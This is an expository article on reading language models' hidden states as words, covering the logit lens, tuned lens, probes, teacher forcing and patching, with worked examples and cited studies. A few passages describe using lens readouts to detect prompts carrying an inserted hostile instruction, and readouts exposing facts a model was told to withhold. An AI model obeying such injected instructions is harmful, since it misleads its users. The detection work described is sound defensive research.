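# Reading a language model's intermediate states as words, and when forced answers mislead

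## Hidden states, output words and the questions a readout can answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every entry in its vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. It does this through dozens of layers of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers try to turn those numbers into words before the computation has finished. Some want to learn what a model has computed but not written, others want to check its written reasoning, and others want to save computing time by stopping once the answer can be read. A readout is any procedure that turns an internal state or a partial run into words or answer probabilities.

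### From one token to the next

Models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In an example from *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page on the inner workings of language models, the model continues the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". It computes this prediction at the last token, "the".

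The model first looks up the token "the" in a table and gets a vector, called its embedding, which encodes little more than the token's identity. In the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, this vector had 512 entries. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that models stack from 12 to 96 or more layers above the embedding.

Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions (never later ones), which is how the vector for "the" comes to carry anything about Miles Davis. Its feedforward part, or MLP, transforms the vector at that one position. Neither part overwrites what was there; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some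 normalisation steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream is the running vector that collects these additions. Its value at one layer and one token position, $h_\ell$, is a hidden state: the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can take one from the middle of the model and put it through the components built to process the final state, although this does not guarantee a meaningful result.

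After the last layer, $L$, comes the output step. The model normalises the final hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, and converts the resulting scores to probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In its standard form, normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The formula includes it because training fits the unembedding to normalised states, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) points out. The unembedding has one row per token. A token's score $z_i$, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised state, so it measures how far the state points in that token's direction. The second formula is the softmax, which makes all the scores positive and scales them to add up to one.

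Suppose the vocabulary held only "trumpet", "horn" and "thing", with logits 3, 2 and 0. The probabilities would be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Sorting tokens by logit gives each a rank, with "trumpet" at rank 1, and the top-k tokens are the k highest. Ranks are easy to read, but they leave out how probable each token is. The token at rank 1 could have a probability of 0.99, or of 0.34 if the three words were almost tied.

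To write text, the model picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it and runs again. The output step applies at every position, not only the last, so a run produces a grid of states, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. The logit lens applies the output step to an earlier layer at the same position. Forced answering runs every layer but cuts the model's written reasoning short at an earlier position. Because one method goes back in layers and the other in positions, findings about one do not automatically apply to the other.

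### KL divergence and probes

Researchers often need to say how far one set of probabilities lies from another, for instance a readout at layer 10 from the model's actual output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If $p$ gives two answers 0.9 and 0.1 while $q$ gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Both put the same answer first, so comparing top tokens would show no difference. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result to 0.31, so researchers have to state which distribution comes first. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to track how changing one reasoning step shifts the answer probabilities read out at a later step.

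A lens maps a hidden state at a given layer to scores over the vocabulary, leaving the choice of words open, whereas a probe is a small classifier that predicts a label the researcher has chosen in advance, such as which of five candidates is the right answer. The researcher runs the model on many inputs with known labels, saves the hidden states, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) use a probe with 20,480 adjustable numbers on a model with about four billion. They keep it small because a large classifier might learn to solve the task itself instead of finding the solution in the hidden state. A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, since forty per cent is poor on a yes-or-no label but rather good with ten candidates.

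### Supplied text, written reasoning and hidden reasoning

Many answers take more than one token, and then it matters who supplies the earlier ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A model will probably begin with "Charles", after which "Darwin" may well be the most probable next token. The longer answer "Charles Robert Darwin" would take three tokens if each name were one token.

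In free generation, the model produces a token, takes it back in as input, and then produces the next. If it opens with "The", everything afterwards continues from "The". In teacher forcing, the researcher feeds in the fixed answer and only records the probability the model gives each token, with the correct tokens already in place before it. If these probabilities are 0.60, 0.02 and 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is their product, about 1.2 per cent, and in free generation the model would almost certainly have skipped "Robert". Yet the plain average of the three is 0.54, and the last token looks nearly certain only because the researcher had already supplied "Charles Robert".

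Teacher forcing began as a training method, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the mismatch it creates between training and use. During training, the next input is always the true token, even when the model predicted something else, but in use the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues use teacher forcing for measurement because it removes the randomness of sampling, which lets them compare a normal run and an altered run token by token on the same answer.

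Many models also write out their reasoning as ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For each token they write, the model reduces a hidden state to that one token, and the next position starts from the token's embedding, although attention can still reach the earlier hidden states. Latent reasoning skips this reduction to a token. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a version in which the model takes its final hidden state at the last position, appends it to the input as if it were the next embedding, and repeats this for a number of steps before writing anything.

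Coconut, one of the two latent-reasoning methods that Li and colleagues study, works this way. The other, CODI, trains a model to answer correctly while matching some of its hidden states to those of a model that reasons in text. Both methods run for six hidden steps in the experiments. Because these steps produce no text, a readout is often the only way to follow the reasoning, and it can't be checked against a written version.

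### Four questions about one state

A researcher who finds the right answer in a hidden state can take this to mean any of four things, and papers do not always say which:

1. Is the information present, in the sense that some decoder can recover it from the state?
2. Would the model say it if stopped here?
3. Has the model settled on it, so that further computation will not change the answer?
4. Does later computation use it?

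For example, a model might be working through a puzzle with three suspects, Ann, Ben and Cara. In this run it will end by naming Cara, and it has just written "The next person to consider is". A probe trained on many such puzzles reads "Cara" from the hidden state, so the information is present, but the next token is "Ben". If a researcher cuts the reasoning off and forces an answer, the model names Ann. If the researcher instead randomly samples twenty continuations from this point, twelve end on Cara, so the answer is not yet fixed. If the researcher erases the direction from which the probe read "Cara", the final answers do not change, so later computation did not rely on that direction.

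A model's final hidden state can contain the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. A label $Z$ is either 0 or 1, the final hidden state equals $Z$, and the logits for the answers "0" and "1" are 0 and $Z-2$. The second logit is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model always answers "0". The second logit still determines $Z$ exactly, so a wrong answer does not show that the model lost the right one during its computation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports earlier findings of something similar in real models, where lens readouts contained facts that researchers had explicitly told the model not to reveal.

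Whether information appears to be present in hidden states also depends on the decoder. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe with a more elaborate reader that the study proposes, using the same hidden states from a CODI model built on GPT-2 and solving arithmetic word problems. The linear probe was slightly better at predicting whether the model would be right if it stopped and answered at once, scoring 0.836 against 0.830 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proposed reader was better at picking the model's eventual answer from four candidates, with 76.1 per cent against 53.4. It also reached 76.2 per cent at judging whether a given number appears in the reference solution, while the linear probe was at chance, with 50.1 per cent. Someone who had tried only the linear probe on that last task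 might have concluded that the information was missing.

It is harder to show that a model has settled on an answer, because a model about to write a name must represent that name whether or not it has chosen it. To separate the two, Han and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing through synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the hidden state one token before the text first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. A probe for the candidate about to appear was correct 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent expected by chance. A probe of the same design for the final answer was correct 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent by chance, and that difference was too small to pass the threshold they had set in advance. Three of the four earlier layers they tried gave the same result, and at the fourth neither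 the upcoming candidate nor the final answer was readable.

The final-answer probe could detect an artificial final-answer signal that the researchers planted in the states, even at a tenth of full strength, though this tests only the kind of signal they planted. The real final answer also became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens ahead, 39.3 per cent four tokens ahead and 85.7 per cent one token ahead. A researcher who had only the last of these numbers could easily mistake a word the model was about to write for a decision.

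The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions in its reasoning mode. Both targets were readable, but the signal for the final answer was far stronger than the signal for the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so nobody yet knows which difference caused the change. Commitment, the point after which a model's answer no longer changes, also depends on how a study measures it. On yes-or-no questions, Li and colleagues scored supplied answers by teacher forcing and found that the scores strongly favored one answer early in the hidden reasoning. Their other readout, however, showed substantial support for both answers until the final step.

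A readout alone cannot answer the fourth question. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 argument by Elazar and colleagues that a successful probe shows that a property can be extracted from the state, but gives no evidence about whether the model uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention, which means changing a hidden state during a run and measuring how the output changes. Ablation removes a state, or one direction in it, by setting it to zero or a neutral value. Patching replaces a state with one from another run. For example, a model reading "The Colosseum is in" may answer "Paris" if it receives a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in". Steering adds a chosen direction to a state to push the output a particular way.

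Such tests can give little evidence that a model uses a variable, even when a probe reads it accurately. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that solves Sudoku and mazes by repeatedly updating its hidden states. Linear probes could read many task variables from those states, but ablating the directions the probes found had weak effects or did about as much damage as ablating random directions.

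## The logit lens: applying the model's output step to an earlier layer

The simplest lens needs no training. A researcher runs the model as usual, saves the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, and puts it through the output step that the model itself applies only after its last layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the output formula with $h_\ell$ in place of $h_L$. Setting $\ell = L$ gives the model's real output, which is a useful way to test the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to do something can backfire, ran this test on every prompt.

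A simplified example leaves out the normalisation and uses two-dimensional states and a vocabulary of three tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) for "Paris", (0.5, 1) for "France" and (0, 1) for "the". An intermediate state of (2, 0.5) gives these tokens scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, so the lens's top token is "Paris". If the remaining layers add (−1, 1) in total, the final state is (1, 1.5) and the scores become 1, 2 and 1.5. The model's top token is then "France", with a probability of about 0.51.

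The first reading contained no error. It simply left out the later layers, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make explicit. If $F_k$ stands for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the final state is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

and the logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. *U-Space* (2026) describes the same step as treating the remaining layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged.

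### What the lens showed in GPT-2

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the method under the name "logit lens" in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. nostalgebraist applied the method to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and nostalgebraist printed the top token for a grid of layers and positions.

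The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses, although some positions skipped a stage. After the fragment "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" for a while before switching to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and ended on a comma, while the actual text continues with "billion". The readings therefore converge on the model's eventual output, whether or not it is correct, and often do so early. When nostalgebraist tracked the rank of the model's eventual first choice, it was usually among the leading candidates by the middle layers.

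nostalgebraist also examined how long the input token stays readable through the lens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into embeddings and states into logits, so applying the lens to a raw embedding more or less returns the input token. After the first layer, hardly any reading looked like the input token. The KL divergence from the final output fell abruptly at that layer and then declined smoothly. nostalgebraist had expected the states to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output, but concluded that GPT-2 converts its inputs into predictions immediately and refines them in the remaining layers.

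That conclusion was too strong. Readers objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so a state can move sharply towards the output without moving equally far from the input. They suggested also measuring the divergence from the input, which nostalgebraist did in an addendum. The jump remained but was far smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

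The lens can miss information that the model uses. In another example, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and at the second "say" the model correctly predicted "plasma". The word ranked low at that position until the very last layers, yet the model must have kept a usable record of it somewhere to copy it. At the first "plasma", the token stayed unusually readable from layer to layer. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words for later copying, but admitted that "G" and "PT" fit this badly because they were not well preserved.

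### Why it works, and why it need not

The lens works only if the direction that stands for "Paris" at the output stands for roughly the same thing many layers earlier. Nothing in training enforces this, though *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) names it as the method's central assumption.

The 2020 post already included an objection to the lens. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer before doing anything else. In the toy example, a quarter turn takes the state (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2). This loses no information, because the next layer could turn the state back. But the lens now gives the three tokens scores of −0.5, 1.75 and 2, so its top token is "the".

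nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models mostly avoid this. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so keeping the old coordinates takes no effort, while rotating everything would take a large, precise update. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which makes many small changes cheaper than one big one.

Belrose and colleagues found evidence that the layers of Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model, make small, cumulative updates. When they removed the layers one at a time, only removing the first seriously harmed the model's performance. They also compared each layer's update with the direction that would most increase the prediction error. At every layer, at least 95 per cent of updates pointed away from that direction. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in size (1 would mean perfect alignment), but far stronger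 than random vectors would give.

Small changes from one layer to the next still add up. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B, which shows which dimensions vary and which vary together. Two extreme dimensions, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison until they were removed. After that, layers were steadily less alike the further apart they were, and the final layer often differed sharply even from those just before it. Because of this coordinate drift, the unembedding, which training fitted to the last layer, can decode an earlier layer incorrectly even when that layer contains all the information.

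### Where the readings break down

The logit lens is least accurate at early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) ran it over 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model and measured how often its top token was the actual next token. This happened 0.7 per cent of the time for the embedding, 3.0 per cent after the first layer, 10.8 per cent after the seventh and 39.0 per cent after the last, where the lens gives the model's own output. Part of the rise must come from work that the later layers do. Part of it arises because the lens decodes earlier layers poorly, since a trained correction raised the figure after the seventh layer from 10.8 to 19.0 per cent without changing the model.

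A flat line near zero is therefore ambiguous. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target word had almost no probability from layer 0 to layer 21 of a 28-layer model, which the paper interprets as meaning that the model had not yet selected any token. The lens would show the same line if the model had already computed the word but represented it in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, is more careful. It applies the lens only to the last ten layers, where readable word fragments appear, and treats these fragments as evidence of what can be decoded, without claiming that they cause the output.

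In some models the lens fails almost throughout. In 2021 nostalgebraist published a second notebook that tried it on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and it extracted nothing useful from the GPT-Neo family. The notebook offered a partial repair, which sends the earlier state through the model's last layer before the output step:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\big)$$

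With the logit lens, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The results for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model were more misleading. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the one the model had just read. A researcher who finds "Paris" in a middle layer of such a model, at a position where "Paris" appears in the prompt, has learned nothing about the model's prediction for the next word.

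Belrose and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that the later layers add roughly the same large vector whatever the text. The model can come to depend on this vector, and setting it to zero gives the output step a kind of state that it never normally receives. The readings then also lean towards certain tokens regardless of context. Averaged over a large body of text, the lens's probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits.

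The plain logit lens can recover some information from a large model's states, but trained lenses can recover more. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) used lens readings from LLaMA-3.3-70B to detect prompts into which someone had inserted a hostile instruction. On two sets of science questions, the plain logit lens scored 0.68 and 0.56, compared with 0.80 and 0.67 for trained lenses, where 0.5 is guessing. The Jacobian lens includes an estimate of the later layers' average effect on a state, which the logit lens leaves out.

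### Reading a single attention head or MLP

Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can apply the same projection to one of its terms. Without the normalisation, the final logit of a token $y$ splits into separate contributions, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out:

$$z_y = w_y\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(w_y\cdot a_\ell + w_y\cdot m_\ell\big)$$

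Here $w_y$ is the token's row in the unembedding, $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors that layer $\ell$'s attention and MLP add. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each reading from its own mix of earlier positions. Their outputs sum to $a_\ell$, so each head also gets its own term. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution.

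A head's raw output must pass through the attention part's output matrix to be in the coordinates of the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested how much this step matters using 100 factual prompts that GPT-2-medium answers correctly. They compared the top 50 tokens for each head with the top 50 for the attention output, the whole layer and the finished model. They found no relation unless they applied the output matrix, in which case the overlap grew with depth, apart from a drop near the end.

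For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", Katz and Belinkov found an attention block that raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1 per cent to 25 per cent. The lens decoded the block's two largest heads as "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that fills a grid with digits. It describes a head that lowers a digit's logit throughout any column that already contains the digit and raises it in columns where the digit is missing. The researchers also ablated such heads rather than rely on the projection alone.

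But a component's top token may not be the word it makes the model output. In the toy model, the vector (−1, 1) scores −1 for "Paris", 0.5 for "France" and 1 for "the", so its own top token is "the". Adding it to the state (2, 0.5) changes the output from "Paris" to "France". Katz and Belinkov show this happening in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The top token for one attention block's output is "John", with "Mary" second at around 2 per cent. After the model adds that output to the residual stream, the top token is "Mary", at almost 93 per cent.

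A deeper limit is that the projection measures only the direct path, meaning the part of a component's output that reaches the unembedding without any later layer acting on it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the effects this omits. The final normalisation rescales everything, though equally for all heads at a given step. A later head may amplify what an earlier one wrote, or cancel it, in which case the direct score can have the wrong sign. A later MLP may also turn a vector unrelated to the answer into a related one. Some components never write anything answer-like because they determine which positions a later head reads from. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls readings of such indirect components "illusory", because the projection presents a side effect of the component as its function.

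Experiments support this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined why models write the wrong sign in mathematical solutions. In Gemma, the late attention heads had a direct score of zero, but ablating them on one task still changed the written sign's lead, because they act through the MLPs after them. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found 45 heads and MLPs in DeepMind's Chinchilla model whose direct effects recovered almost all of its performance on multiple-choice questions. Even among these, a component's total effect followed its direct effect "only somewhat".

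Pettyjohn and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind with trained lenses, so drifting coordinates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an eight-billion-parameter model, they ranked six types of component by how much toxic vocabulary the lens read from them, and again by how much the model's toxicity fell when they modified them. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.43. Six types are too few for that number to mean much, but the mismatch was large at the extremes. MLP outputs looked the least toxic, yet modifying them reduced toxicity the most. Modifying the inputs to the MLPs, which looked very toxic, made the model more toxic.

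### A correct count that does not reach the output

Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as showing what the model would predict if computation stopped at a given layer. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the model does not stop there, and the word "predict" suggests that it already had an answer, which later layers then kept or changed. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that something like this happens when models count letters.

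Their prompts stop just before the count of a letter in a word, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", so the next token should be the count. They gave 10,000 of these prompts, balanced between the answers 1, 2 and 3, to Qwen 2.5, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 models, all from 2024 and with two to nine billion parameters. Accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost regardless of the word, while LLaMA spread its answers nearly evenly.

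The correct count could still be read from the model's intermediate states, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to read the count from the state at the word's last token, with no word appearing in both training and test data. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers. Chance would be 25 per cent for a letter that occurs from zero to three times, with equal numbers of words for each count. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy dropped below 80 per cent at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost by that point.

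These trained probes found the correct count. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the probability of the model's final answer and that of the correct one, over about 100 items that the model got wrong. The gap widened mainly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads 9 and its MLP 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost all of the widening came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed much the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the last layers suppress a correct answer.

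The gap alone does not support that conclusion. Since every item ended in a wrong answer, the gap had to be positive by the last layer. A growing gap also doesn't distinguish suppressing the right answer from failing to promote it enough. Suppose the right answer is "2" and a middle layer gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.01 each, so the gap is zero. If the last layer gives them 0.5 and 0.2, the gap has grown to 0.3, even though the probability of the right answer has risen twentyfold.

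Patching gives more direct evidence. Datta and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different counts, such as the a's and the p's in "apple", and copied the states of single heads from the first run into the second. Copying one head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer consistently reduced the model's preference for the first prompt's correct answer, by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two runs. But they used only pairs in which the model preferred the right answer to the first prompt, so the patching does not show what that head does when the model is about to miscount.

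The study shows that a correct answer can be recovered from inside a model that answers at chance. The probes' count would have wrongly predicted Qwen's answer for most words that contain the letter more than once.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a case in which the correct answer shows up through the lens at middle layers but disappears by later ones. Llama-3.2-1B had to classify texts after seeing worked examples, some with misleading labels. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, the lens gave the correct label almost 100 per cent of the time, with both misleading and ordinary examples. By layer 14, its accuracy had fallen to 0 per cent with the misleading examples, but also to 49 per cent with the ordinary ones, so the misleading labels cannot explain the whole loss. Patching supported the role of these layers, since restoring the five most important ones recovered 89.2 per cent of the difference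 between the two conditions. The near-perfect accuracy at the middle layers, far above the model's final accuracy, could also come partly from the lens favouring the target words.

Some correct readings will be luck, because checking every layer gives the right answer several chances to appear. In *Darkness Visible*, with the trained correction, the true next token came first at one or more of 13 stages (the embedding and 12 layers) for 47 per cent of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39 per cent. Some of the other 8 per cent may therefore be lucky matches rather than answers that the model computed and then dropped.

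## The tuned lens and other trained translations

The trained correction that improved the readings in *Darkness Visible* is called the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to repair two faults of the logit lens, which leaves out whatever the later layers usually add and assumes that every layer uses the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens adjusts the hidden state before the output step:

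$$q^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The bias term, $b_\ell$, is a vector that stands in for the later layers' typical contribution and is the same for every text. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s coordinates into the final layer's. Multiplying by $A_\ell$ and adding $b_\ell$ is an affine map, and each layer has its own. If $A_\ell$ leaves its input unchanged and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

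In the earlier toy example, the remaining layers moved the state from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1.5), which changed the top token from "Paris" to "France". If those layers add roughly (−1, 1) for any text, training will set the bias term close to (−1, 1), and the tuned lens will give "France" at the earlier layer. If the model had also rotated its states by 90 degrees, the matrix could rotate them back.

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the model itself, to minimise the average KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q^{(\ell)})$ from the model's final distribution $p$. Because the target is the model's own output and not the true next word, learning facts that the model lacks would not help the lens reduce this divergence. Belrose and colleagues started every map as the identity and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on a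 machine with eight graphics processors. Training a new unembedding for every layer would take far more resources, because in the largest GPT-2 each one would have about 80 million entries, compared with 2.6 million in $A_\ell$.

### Gains over the logit lens

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave plausible continuations at layers where the logit lens had failed, and its average probabilities were much closer to the model's own. Belrose and colleagues also found that the tuned lens had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts real text, than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens also worked on BLOOM.

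A lens trained for one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with a modest loss. The loss was smaller where the two layers' hidden states had similar covariance (rank correlation −0.78), which fits the idea that the matrix corrects for changes in coordinates between layers. Lenses also transferred between related models. One trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte more divergence than a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

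Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompts into which an attacker had inserted an instruction to print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer option at every layer of Pythia 12B and gave these records to an outlier detector trained only on normal prompts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is guessing. But a simpler method, which measured how unusual the hidden state was at one middle layer without decoding any words, did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks.

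### Causal basis extraction

A lens can predict the output well while relying on features that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues devised causal basis extraction. It first looks for the direction $v$ in the hidden state that matters most to the lens. To erase a direction, the method sets the state's component along it to its average over many texts, and the influence of the direction is the average change in the lens's output $f$:

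$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(h \text{ with } v \text{ erased})\big)\big]$$

After finding the most influential direction, the researchers repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They then erase each direction from the model's hidden states during a run, let the remaining layers continue, and measure how much the model's actual output changes.

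At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the directions that the lens barely used slightly changed the model's output.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's and the model's outputs also change in the same way. They replaced the part of a state that lay along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part of a state from another text, then compared the changes in the two outputs. The changes agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

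These tests show that the lens relies on directions that affect the final output, but not that a word read at layer 10 is what layer 10 represents. A lens that predicted the final answer directly could pass both tests if it used the same early clues that the model later uses to produce that answer.

More than one learned matrix can translate well between layers. On GPT-2 small, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a restricted lens whose matrix could differ from the identity in only 64 directions. At the last layer, its KL divergence was within 7 per cent of the unrestricted lens's. Cutting the unrestricted matrix down to its own 64 best directions raised the divergence by 54 per cent, so the restricted lens must have learned a different map that predicts about as well.

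### Giving the answer too early

In the toy example, the tuned lens gave "France" at a layer where the state pointed to "Paris". If the model was using "Paris" as a step to reach "France", the lens hid that step. The lens is trained only to predict the final output, which encourages this.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, avoided the tuned lens for this reason. They asked Llama-2 models to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the middle layers the logit lens gave the English "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. They argued that a tuned lens would "optimize away" the English stage, because it is trained to bring every layer's reading closer to the Chinese output. They did not run the tuned lens to test this.

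*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer "red" to one prompt, the model first had to work out "Mars". "Mars" is an intermediate concept, which is one the model needs to reach the answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" below 58 per cent of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the depth onward. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but it ranked below predictions of the output. On a protein sequence the tuned lens gave the next letter, and on a poem it gave whitespace.

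Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the failure, so the prompts can't show how common it is. But the tuned lens also came last in a larger comparison of how well three lenses recover intermediate concepts. The researchers suggest that it detects early signs of what kind of token is coming and then gives the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at 38 per cent of the depth doesn't show that the model already had the answer, because the state may have indicated only that a colour was coming. Similar questions with other colours as answers would help to separate these explanations.

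At still earlier layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes largely from its bias term, a fixed vector added to every state regardless of the input. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity. When they removed the bias term, the two lenses gave almost the same readings.

A fixed vector can improve a lens's KL divergence score. If a lens had to give the same distribution $q$ for every text, its average divergence from the model's output would be smallest when $q$ equals the average of all the model's outputs, $\bar p = \mathbb{E}[p]$. That average favours common tokens such as commas and "the". A decoder that extracts no information from a hidden state therefore still gives sensible-looking words, and it matches the model better than the logit lens's nonsensical output does.

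This complicates a finding by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. Using tuned lenses on Pythia-6.9B, they found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top readings after the first layer, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine. But a lens that depended mainly on its bias term would produce much the same pattern even if the model were not guessing. Gupta and colleagues modified the lens to check that their readings reflect information in the early layers, and Gurnee and colleagues studied a different model, so the bias explanation may not fully apply. Still, the frequency counts alone support only the claim that the lens can extract little from this layer beyond frequent words, which is weaker than the claim that the model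 is guessing those words.

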